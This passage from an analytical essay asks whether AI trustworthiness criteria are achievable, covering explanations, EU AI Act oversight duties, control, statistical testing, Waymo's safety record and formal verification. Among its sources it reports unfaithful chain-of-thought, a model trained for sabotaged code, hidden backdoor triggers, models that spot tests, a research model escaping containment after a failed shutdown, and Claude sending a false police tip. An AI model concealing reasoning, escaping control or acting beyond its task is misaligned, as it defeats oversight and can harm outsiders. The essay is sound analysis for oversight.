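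The claim that large models cannot be explained is therefore too strong. Researchers can explain some steps of some outputs, and the methods are improving quickly. But they mostly cannot take an arbitrary output, give the reasons for it, and show that those reasons are the right ones. Automation may not solve this problem soon. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had AI agents explain the parts of 84 small circuits. They found the agents promising, but concluded that reliable validation "remains the key obstacle".

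### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might make the other methods unnecessary if that reasoning showed what influenced the answer. To test whether it does, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favors option B. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

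In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent to 89.9 percent, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The newest DeepSeek model in the test had the highest rate, so low rates aren't inevitable.

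Young also found that the models acknowledged the hint in their working text about 87.5 percent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 percent of the time. He suggests that the models suppress the information, but the answers may omit the hint because they are short and leave most things out. Either way, a person who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

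Training can also widen the gap between a model's stated reasoning and its behavior. When Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards that encouraged exploiting hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time. A model's internal numerical values may be a better guide than its stated reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple detectors on these values before the model had written any reasoning. The detectors predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as an AI monitor that read the full reasoning.

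Planted hints are an artificial test, and a model that omits a hint may still report the rest of its reasoning accurately. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that written reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even if it is not a faithful record. Monitoring only requires that the text contain warning signs often enough to be worth reading, but an applicant who wants to know why a program rejected her needs the stated reason to be the real one in her case.

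### What the explanations are for

People want explanations for different purposes, and some require more accuracy than others. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, writes that engineers want to find and fix flaws, users want to know when they can rely on a system, and policymakers want to guard against bias and give people some say in decisions about them. In practice, engineers get most of the benefit. In a 2020 study of 20 organizations that used explanation methods, most used them internally to check and debug their models.

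An unreliable explanation can be good enough for finding faults, because it only has to suggest where to look. Anthropic examined a model deliberately trained to write sabotaged code. The model's J-space contained the words "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests where its output looked unremarkable. An investigator can check such a lead with other tests, and loses only some time if it is wrong.

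Some faults can be detected without an explanation. To find out whether a hiring program disadvantages women, an auditor can compare the scores of equally qualified men and women. The auditor needs a fair measure of qualification and enough people in each group, which can be hard to get, but does not need to know how the program works. Knowing how it works would also not be enough to show whether it is fair. In 2020, exam officials in England assigned grades with a simple formula that gave weight to each school's past results. The formula was easy to explain, but it favored rich schools, and students protested in cities around the country. Kieseberg and colleagues' argument is weakest here, because a measured gap in outcomes is better evidence of bias than most explanations could be. An explanation would still help the developer remove the cause.

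Testing a system's security depends only partly on being able to explain how the system works. Testers can attack a system they don't understand and record how often they succeed. But a saboteur can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and outside testers are unlikely to guess the phrase. Looking inside the model might then be the only practical way to find the flaw.

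The more conditions change, the less reliably a program's past results predict its behavior. If a program has found 90 percent of tumors in a large trial, a hospital with similar patients and scanners can expect roughly the same, whether or not anyone can explain why. But if the program relies on a watermark that one clinic puts on the scans of its sickest patients, it will fail at a hospital without the watermark. An explanation could reveal this in advance, and so could a trial at several hospitals. Such shortcuts also complicate the choice between accuracy and explanation, because some of the opaque program's ten-point lead might come from them and disappear at other hospitals.

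Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, offer a definition that fits these cases. A system is trustworthy to someone if it works properly in its context and that person would be justified in believing that it does. An explanation is one way to justify that belief. In their example, a new cancer detection system is trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who does not. A good clinical trial would also justify the oncologist's belief, probably better than a course on neural networks would.

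A trial is much less useful to someone who wants to contest a decision. A rejected loan applicant learns little from hearing that the lender's program is right 95 percent of the time, since her case may be among the other 5 percent. To challenge the decision, she has to know what it was based on, so that she can point out, for example, that a late payment belonged to someone with the same name. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* adds that people may need explanations to give informed consent to automated decisions. Statistics are not a good substitute for explanations in either case, so the critique is strongest here.

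### The legal right to an explanation

European law already gives people a claim of this kind. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy. She asked the credit agency how it had reached this result, but the agency resisted, citing trade secrets.

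The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the agency considers some of the information secret, it must give that information to the authority or court handling the case, which decides how much she may see.

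This requires much less than a full account of the model. An agency can find out how a different payment history would have changed the score by entering one and running the program again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The method works even when the model is opaque. An agency that relies on attribution scores instead could easily give false advice. Rerunning the program works better for credit scoring, where a file has a limited number of entries to vary, than for a program that reads whole job applications. Such a program might respond to thousands of small changes in wording, few of which would mean anything to the applicant.

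Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the organization that uses it. The system must be transparent enough for that organization to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits. They must describe technical means of explaining outputs only "where applicable", so the article does not require every high-risk system to have such means.

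Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision about them on the output of most kinds of listed high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If asked, the organization must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, but not where other EU law already provides it.

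An employer can usually describe the role of a program, for example that it ranked 400 applicants and a manager interviewed the top 20. The main elements of the decision are harder to describe. If the manager rejected everyone below twentieth place without reading their applications, the main element was a score that the manager may be unable to explain. It is unclear from the article's wording whether naming the score would be enough. A cautious employer might therefore have someone read the applications and form their own reasons, which would benefit the applicants even though nobody had explained the model.

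American law has been less demanding. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a man challenged the use of a risk assessment program at his sentencing. Brookings notes that neither the program's lack of explainability nor its possible racial bias counted as a violation of due process.

### Is this more than we ask of people?

Kieseberg and colleagues also object that the criteria amount to "asking more from AI than from humans". People typically can't explain how they reach their decisions, many of which are subconscious. A driver who overlooks another car often has no idea why. They argue that we usually check only whether people's decisions are roughly correct, and if the decisions aren't, we correct them or make the person at fault face consequences.

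Psychological research supports them. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right by almost four to one over the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. The result closely resembles those of the planted-hint experiments, and on this evidence people would not do obviously better than the models at explaining their choices.

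One reply is that people can be questioned. A patient can ask a radiologist why she ignored a shadow on a scan, and a lawyer can cross-examine her. People can also question a chatbot and get a fluent answer. But human institutions don't depend entirely on accurate introspection. An appeal court asks whether a judge's reasons are legally sound and fit the evidence, not whether they caused her ruling. The judge has also committed herself to those reasons, and litigants can object if she decides the next similar case differently.

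An official who receives a recommendation from an opaque AI program could write down reasons that justify the decision, and answer for them, without knowing how the program reached its recommendation. But the official might invent respectable reasons for whatever the program recommends. Reviewers might not notice unless they also compared many decisions and found, for example, that they kept going against people from one neighborhood.

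Another reply is that people can be punished, a fact Kieseberg and colleagues themselves rely on when they describe how we deal with human error. With a program, the punishment has to fall on the company that made it or the organization that used it, and showing which was at fault requires a record of what happened. So it seems fair to expect more documentation of a program than of an employee, who can lose her job or her license.

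The difference in scale may matter most. A radiologist who tends to miss one kind of tumor endangers her own patients, and a colleague who reads the same scan may well catch the mistake. If 300 hospitals use the same program, the same blind spot affects patients at all of them, and running a second copy will not catch the mistake. This is a good reason to demand more evidence about a program than about one doctor, although the evidence need not be an explanation. Using the same program everywhere can also make rare errors easier to detect, because the hospitals can combine their results and find an error long before any one of them would have noticed it alone.

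## Do the criteria require control that people do not have?

People who can't learn why an AI system gave an output may still notice that the output is wrong and do something about it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act depends on this. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The system must enable its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

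- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and detect faults
- stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency called automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

An organization can grant the last two abilities by changing its software and job descriptions. The first three depend on what overseers know and how closely they pay attention, which a provider can encourage but not guarantee. The wording on automation bias is especially modest, since a radiologist can know that people over-rely on software and still do so herself.

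Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check helps less if both people start by looking at the system's answer than if they work independently. EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and a false match can do great harm in those settings.

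### Can overseers do what the law expects?

A 2022 review by Ben Green of the University of Michigan was perhaps the first systematic challenge to rules of this kind. He compared 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such tools, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also thought the policies did some harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and then blame the front-line employee who failed to correct it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before seeking public approval.

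Walter (2023) applied a similar test to the draft AI Act, which he criticized for ignoring the possibility that overseers make mistakes. He argued that organizations should use human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand. His evidence included an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations.

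In a later and much larger experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants got a system designed to be fair, and others got a generic one that discriminated. In a conference summary, the researchers report that participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not bias about nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

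These professionals went against the system's recommendations 45 percent of the time, but they did so about as often when the advice was fair as when it was discriminatory, so their interventions did not work as a check on discrimination. Someone who sees one application at a time may have no way of noticing a pattern that an auditor would find by comparing many decisions, and Article 14 is mainly about people who watch a system while it is running.

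Overseers also miss errors that are visible in a single case. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group graded about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Experience helped a good deal, but the wrong suggestions still misled experts on scans they could probably have graded correctly by themselves.

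Human oversight sometimes works, however. The Parliament Magazine describes human operators who took over when their autonomous car was getting into danger, and child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. In a series of experiments in the Netherlands, citizens and civil servants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In one of the experiments, though, citizens were more likely to follow advice from either source when it fitted a stereotype.

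The successful overseers probably had information of their own. An operator can see the road, and a child welfare worker may know things about a family that are missing from the data. Explaining the algorithm seems to be a poor substitute for such information. In another experiment reported in the magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they had been told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds.

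It also matters whether the overseer is better at the task than the system. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This complicates Article 14's requirement for human oversight, because organizations will often buy a system because it outperforms their staff.

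A more accurate system is also harder to oversee, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. A person overseeing a program that makes one error in a thousand decisions is looking for something even rarer.

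Appointing an overseer is therefore weak evidence of control, though human oversight can still be worthwhile. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a trade-off for regulators between checklists, which are simple but may not detect ineffective oversight, and experiments, which are more informative but expensive and specific to one setting.

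Airports partly solve this problem with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and records whether screeners notice. A hospital or a bank could similarly plant known errors among a program's recommendations and require its overseers to catch, say, 80 percent of them under normal working conditions. Some organizations could probably meet this standard for gross errors, but the Joint Research Centre's results suggest that few would meet it for discrimination.

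### Assuming that the system will fail

The computer scientists who would drop the demand for explanations would rely on control instead. In *Controllable AI*, Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues (2023) assume that no AI system is trustworthy. They argue that an organization must therefore be able to tell when a system strays too far from its target or typical behavior, and then recalibrate it or shut it down. They compare this to digestion, which science still does not fully understand, although anyone can tell when it has gone badly wrong.

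Controllable AI weakens several of the official requirements even where they don't conflict with each other. It treats explainability as one possible tool for detecting faults, and it drops the requirement of environmental and societal well-being, partly because that would be hard to apply to military systems. Kieseberg and colleagues also predict that competing companies and nations will not choose explainable systems if these are less powerful. They may well be right, but a law with large enough fines could change that choice, so the prediction is not a reason for lawmakers to give up on explainability.

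Their methods for detecting faults include plausibility limits. For example, a diagnosis of testicular cancer in a biologically female patient must be a mistake, and people can see that without understanding the program. Limits can also come from business knowledge. A telephone company knows roughly how much traffic to expect on a weekday or a holiday, so it can question a forecast far outside that range. Factories already use similar checks on readings from possibly faulty sensors. Where fixed limits are too crude, developers can train a second model on different data, perhaps with fewer or simpler features, and investigate when the main system's output differs too much from the second model's.

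Other methods deal with a fault after it is detected. An extra set of rules can overrule the system and trigger a warning, for example by rejecting any decision that would injure someone, even if the network rates it as the best option. An organization can also keep a fallback without AI, which may be less exact but is easy to explain. Kieseberg and colleagues insist that developers plan for failure from the beginning, because these controls don't work well when added to a finished product.

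The methods also have drawbacks. An emergency override that lets the owner remove a misbehaving system also gives attackers something to look for, and Kieseberg and colleagues concede that most security researchers would call it a weakness. A fallback works only while people can still use it. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centers where doctors had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found such growths fell from 28 to 22 percent after its introduction. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline, but a hospital that plans to switch off its AI in an emergency should check whether its doctors have stayed in practice.

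### How many alarms are false?

Controllable AI requires much less than a full explanation of every output, but whether that makes it easier to achieve depends largely on how rare errors are. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, of which 0.1 percent are wrong. An automatic check that catches 90 percent of the errors and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the correct decisions would be good by most standards.

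| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct decisions | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The check produces 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 12 is real. It also misses 100 errors. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the alarms would take about 900 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work for one person. That is much less work than reviewing all million decisions, and it would be worth paying for when the decisions are about cancer scans, but not when they are about which advertisement to show.

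The reviewers also make mistakes. If they correct 80 percent of the errors they see, they remove 720 of the original 1,000. If they also reverse 5 percent of the correct decisions that the check flagged, they add about 500 new errors, for a final total of around 780. The organization would have examined almost 11,000 cases to reduce its errors by less than a quarter. If the reviewers reversed more than about 7 percent of those correct decisions, the procedure would create more errors than it removed.

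A check that flags outputs less readily can reduce the false alarms, but it usually misses more errors. Checks work best on plainly impossible outputs, because a rule against them hardly ever flags a correct decision. Kieseberg and colleagues mainly want to detect conclusions that are far from correct, and their approach seems achievable for these. But serious errors often look ordinary. When a program wrongly rejects a creditworthy applicant, its output looks the same as a correct rejection.

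Detecting that a system has changed is easier than finding its individual errors. If the error rate in the example doubled to 0.2 percent, the check would raise about 11,780 alarms instead of 10,890. Chance alone would usually change the total by only 100 or so if the alarms are independent, so the organization would know that something was wrong before it knew which decisions were affected. With 10,000 decisions instead of a million, the expected number of alarms would rise from about 109 to 118, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A small clinic therefore has less control over the same program than a large hospital network does.

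### What a check has to know

Detecting a system's errors requires some knowledge of the right answer that does not come from the system. A plausibility limit relies on knowledge of what is impossible or very unlikely, and an overriding rule relies on knowledge of what is unacceptable. A rule that caps the dose of a drug is easy to apply because a computer can compare two numbers. A rule against decisions that harm people is much harder to apply because something first has to predict which decisions will do so, and that may be as difficult as the original task.

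A second model has a different limitation because it can miss the same cases as the first and can be wrong when the two disagree. Suppose the opaque program that finds 900 of 1,000 tumors and the explainable one that finds 800 have 760 of those tumors in common. The opaque program then finds 140 that the explainable one misses, the explainable one finds 40 that the opaque one misses, and both miss the remaining 60. Comparing the programs would reveal at most 40 of the opaque program's 100 misses. It would also produce 140 disagreements in which the opaque program was right, and the comparison alone would not show which program was right in each case.

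The hospital could still benefit from giving a further examination to every patient whom either program flags. It would then find up to 940 tumors but would also examine more healthy people. The gain depends on how much the two programs' mistakes differ. If developers trained both on scans from the same clinic with the same mislabeled cases, the programs would share many mistakes, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

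Sometimes later events show whether a judgment was right. A missed tumor usually grows until someone finds it, and a borrower either repays or does not. But a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can identify bad loans from its records much more readily than mistaken rejections. For tasks such as drafting a legal argument or giving advice, there may be no later event that shows whether the output was right.

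Control is therefore most achievable where people already know a lot about the task, as in much of industry and some of medicine. It is least achievable where organizations use AI because nobody there can do the task well. In those cases, the approach has mostly replaced the difficulty of explaining the system with the difficulty of recognizing its errors.

### Stopping and noticing

Events in 2026 showed that the ability to stop an AI system can be very different from the ability to notice its errors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. A companion page, *Control Room*, describes a central system that can, within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, halt the output of any job running a model on the company's research infrastructure. The system is designed to keep working when other systems fail, and to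 stop the models if it goes down itself.

In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring worked but the automatic shutdown failed. A research model got out of its restricted environment on September 20. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. After the shutdown failed, the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

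Stopping within 35 seconds is an achievable standard, and an inspector could check it by giving the order and timing the stop. But the 35 seconds start only once a person or program has decided to intervene.

A stop button would not have helped when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic did not know about the tip at the time. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages on July 18. It filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information on a case. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told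 them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after it was sent.

The tip did little damage because a simple spam filter on the website stopped it from reaching detectives before anyone knew that an AI model was involved. This supports Kieseberg and colleagues' preference for plain checks around a system, although the website had the filter only because the public also sends it junk.

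Anthropic has disclosed unintended actions by its models on real outside systems, most recently in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that it identified one serious incident from January only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had overlooked the set that contained it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe.

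That is a considerable effort, and the result is somewhat reassuring. But if the second stage had wrongly flagged even 0.1 percent of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had to check 9,200 false alarms to find four real incidents. A model that reviews transcripts from closely related models may also share some of their blind spots, as a second tumor program does when it has learned from the same scans.

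Companies can detect problems sooner if they pay to monitor models during use. OpenAI's expanded monitoring checks a model's written reasoning and internal state, and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator that can alert staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this takes computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use. A leading AI company can evidently afford that, but a town council that screens benefit claims with a purchased system may lack the money or the necessary access to the model.

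The speed of noticing is also much harder to verify than the speed of stopping. A company can average its detection times only for the faults it has found, so one that searches badly could still report excellent times. Planting known faults would give a fairer measure, as it does with baggage screeners, but it would be less reliable for models that can recognize when they are being tested.

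## How far can testing and proof show that a system meets the criteria?

Planting known faults shows whether overseers catch them, but not how often the system fails by itself. To measure that, a tester has to run the system on many ordinary cases and count the failures. This works well when failures are fairly common. If a program misjudges about 2 percent of scans, a trial on 10,000 scans will produce around 200 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third of a percentage point. It works less well when failures are so rare that a trial may not contain any.

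### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its chance of failing each trial is p, the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence sets this chance to 5 percent and solves for p, because a system with a higher failure rate would pass every trial less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

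To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. A company that makes medical software can afford to run that many trials.

For the most demanding targets, the same rule requires impractically long tests. Aviation engineers often quote a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Such a strict target is still defensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the limit, as usually quoted, excludes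 software faults, although software was the hardest part to test.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

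Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, a less than fourfold increase in the average time between failures took almost twelve times as much testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester has to build up a clean record again after each repair. This is a particular problem for AI, because retraining can change a very large number of internal values, which makes the old version's good record only indirect evidence about the new version.

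Other evidence can add to a record of running without failure, but usually not much. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who knows nothing else about a system, and has watched it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it even odds of lasting another 1,000. To expect a million hours after that test, the observer would need to have been almost that confident before it began. The maker's history could supply that confidence. But if a company's method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a standard formula puts the chance of an eleventh success at only 11 in 12.

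Testers can sometimes run a system faster than it would run in actual use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a day would take about 1.3 years to test to the same standard, instead of a million years, if each input took a tenth of a second to check. Many AI systems are closer to this than to a flight computer. A lender might make a few hundred decisions a day, and its program could process a year's worth in minutes. But testers need to know which answers were right, so the supply of cases with known answers usually limits how much they can test such systems.

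The international standard for safety-related electronic systems, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most critical class. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognizes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### What the trials have to resemble

All these figures assume that the trials include the same kinds of case as actual use, in the same proportions. Suppose a tumor program passes 30,000 trials, of which only 30 involve children. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for the mix of patients tested, but about 10 percent for children. The figures also assume that the trials are independent, which they would not be if the 30,000 scans came from the same 300 patients.

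Test results predict how often a system will fail in use only if it receives similar inputs and behaves the same way as it did in testing. A failure rate of one in a million is excellent if inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker will look for an input that makes the system fail and then use it repeatedly. Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

General-purpose chatbots pose a further problem because nobody can list their uses in advance. A developer can sample last month's conversations, but people will ask about other things next month, partly because of what a new version can do. A chatbot's measured error rate is therefore best read as applying to the particular set of questions tested.

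### Self-driving cars

Driving is close to the best case for testing. It has a human benchmark (Britain's 2024 law on automated vehicles refers to careful and competent human drivers), the failures that matter are hard to overlook, and police have recorded them for decades.

Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that developers could not establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving alone before releasing them. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, 12.5 years. If the cars did sometimes kill people, estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles,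 or about 400 years for the same fleet. Testing injury rates would take fewer miles, because injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths.

Ten years later, the mileage exists. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its figures for crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, are far below its estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

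| Type of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The top row means that Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The human figures depend on adjustments, including one for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes falls from 82 percent to about 74 percent.

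The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has checked the earlier part of this record. Its researchers discarded duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report, then compared what remained with human driving in the same places. According to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. But in San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35 percent, and in Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for humans, though on a small sample.

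Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough to compare fatality rates. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if nobody dies. *Has Waymo caused a fatal crash*, an article by the law firm Reyes Law, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026, with causation unproven. In Dallas that month, a man died after another car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). With three deaths on record, the mileage needed would rise to about 710 million.

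Crashes like the one in Dallas, where the Waymo was not to blame, belong in the comparison because the human death rate also includes deaths the driver could not have prevented. Leaving out blameless crashes on one side only would bias the result. Many of the other Waymo crashes are similar. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examines 45 crashes over six months of 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 24 of them the Waymo wasn't moving, and in another 7 someone hit it from behind.

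The record also covers only city streets, not freeways, in places with little snow, and its 271 million miles are spread across many versions of the software. Waymo uses a safety case, rather than these figures, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not miles driven. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and nobody can do the same for other companies. IIHS president David Harkey said current data collection could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Reporting mileage would cost little compared with driving the miles.

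So testing can show that an AI system is safer than people at a hard task, at least for injuries. But most of this evidence came after the cars were already carrying passengers, and Kalra and Paddock were right that the company could not have had it beforehand. A regulator who accepts this kind of evidence has to allow a system limited use based on weaker evidence, then expand its use as the record grows.

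### What a proof can cover

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. For example, tests of a program for sorting lists show whether it works on the lists tested, while a proof that the program works applies to every possible list. If developers could find such proofs for AI, they would not need to infer from tests how rare failures are.

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that appears to be an obstacle to showing that a system meets the criteria. He showed that no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof can be illustrated with a checker that could tell whether any given program would ever open a certain valve. We could take any program X that has no access to the valve and add an instruction to open the valve once X finishes. The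 combined program would open the valve exactly when X finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs, so such a checker can't exist.

In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used an argument of this kind to show that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Their result is correct, but it is a much weaker obstacle than it sounds, because Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. It is still possible to prove things about particular programs, or to build a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". A regulator could reject any program that gets that result, leaving developers to write programs the checker can handle.

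Developers have proved properties of some demanding software. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into machine instructions, and a machine-checked proof shows that its main stages preserve what the code does. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers on randomly generated programs. They found errors in every ordinary compiler, but after about six years of computing time they had found no mistranslation in the parts of CompCert that the proof covered. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but had not yet done so for any. Proofs can now give that assurance for some problems, as they do for the main stages of CompCert.

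Rice's theorem does not apply to an ordinary image classifier, because the classifier performs a fixed number of operations and stops. In that respect it is easier to verify than a compiler, but its size makes verification difficult.

A small network shows how verification works. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two units. One unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with −x. The network adds the two outputs, and the verifier has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the unit for −x outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. If x is negative or zero, the unit for x outputs 0, and the sum is again at most 1. Together, these two short calculations prove the limit for all of the infinitely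 many possible inputs.

Splitting 30 units could produce more than a billion combinations, and a large network has millions of units. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting by tightening their estimates. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 units. For example, they proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Leading tools can now handle image networks with millions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. An annual verification competition has included a network with 138 million, although only for narrow questions. Some openly published language models have about a trillion parameters.

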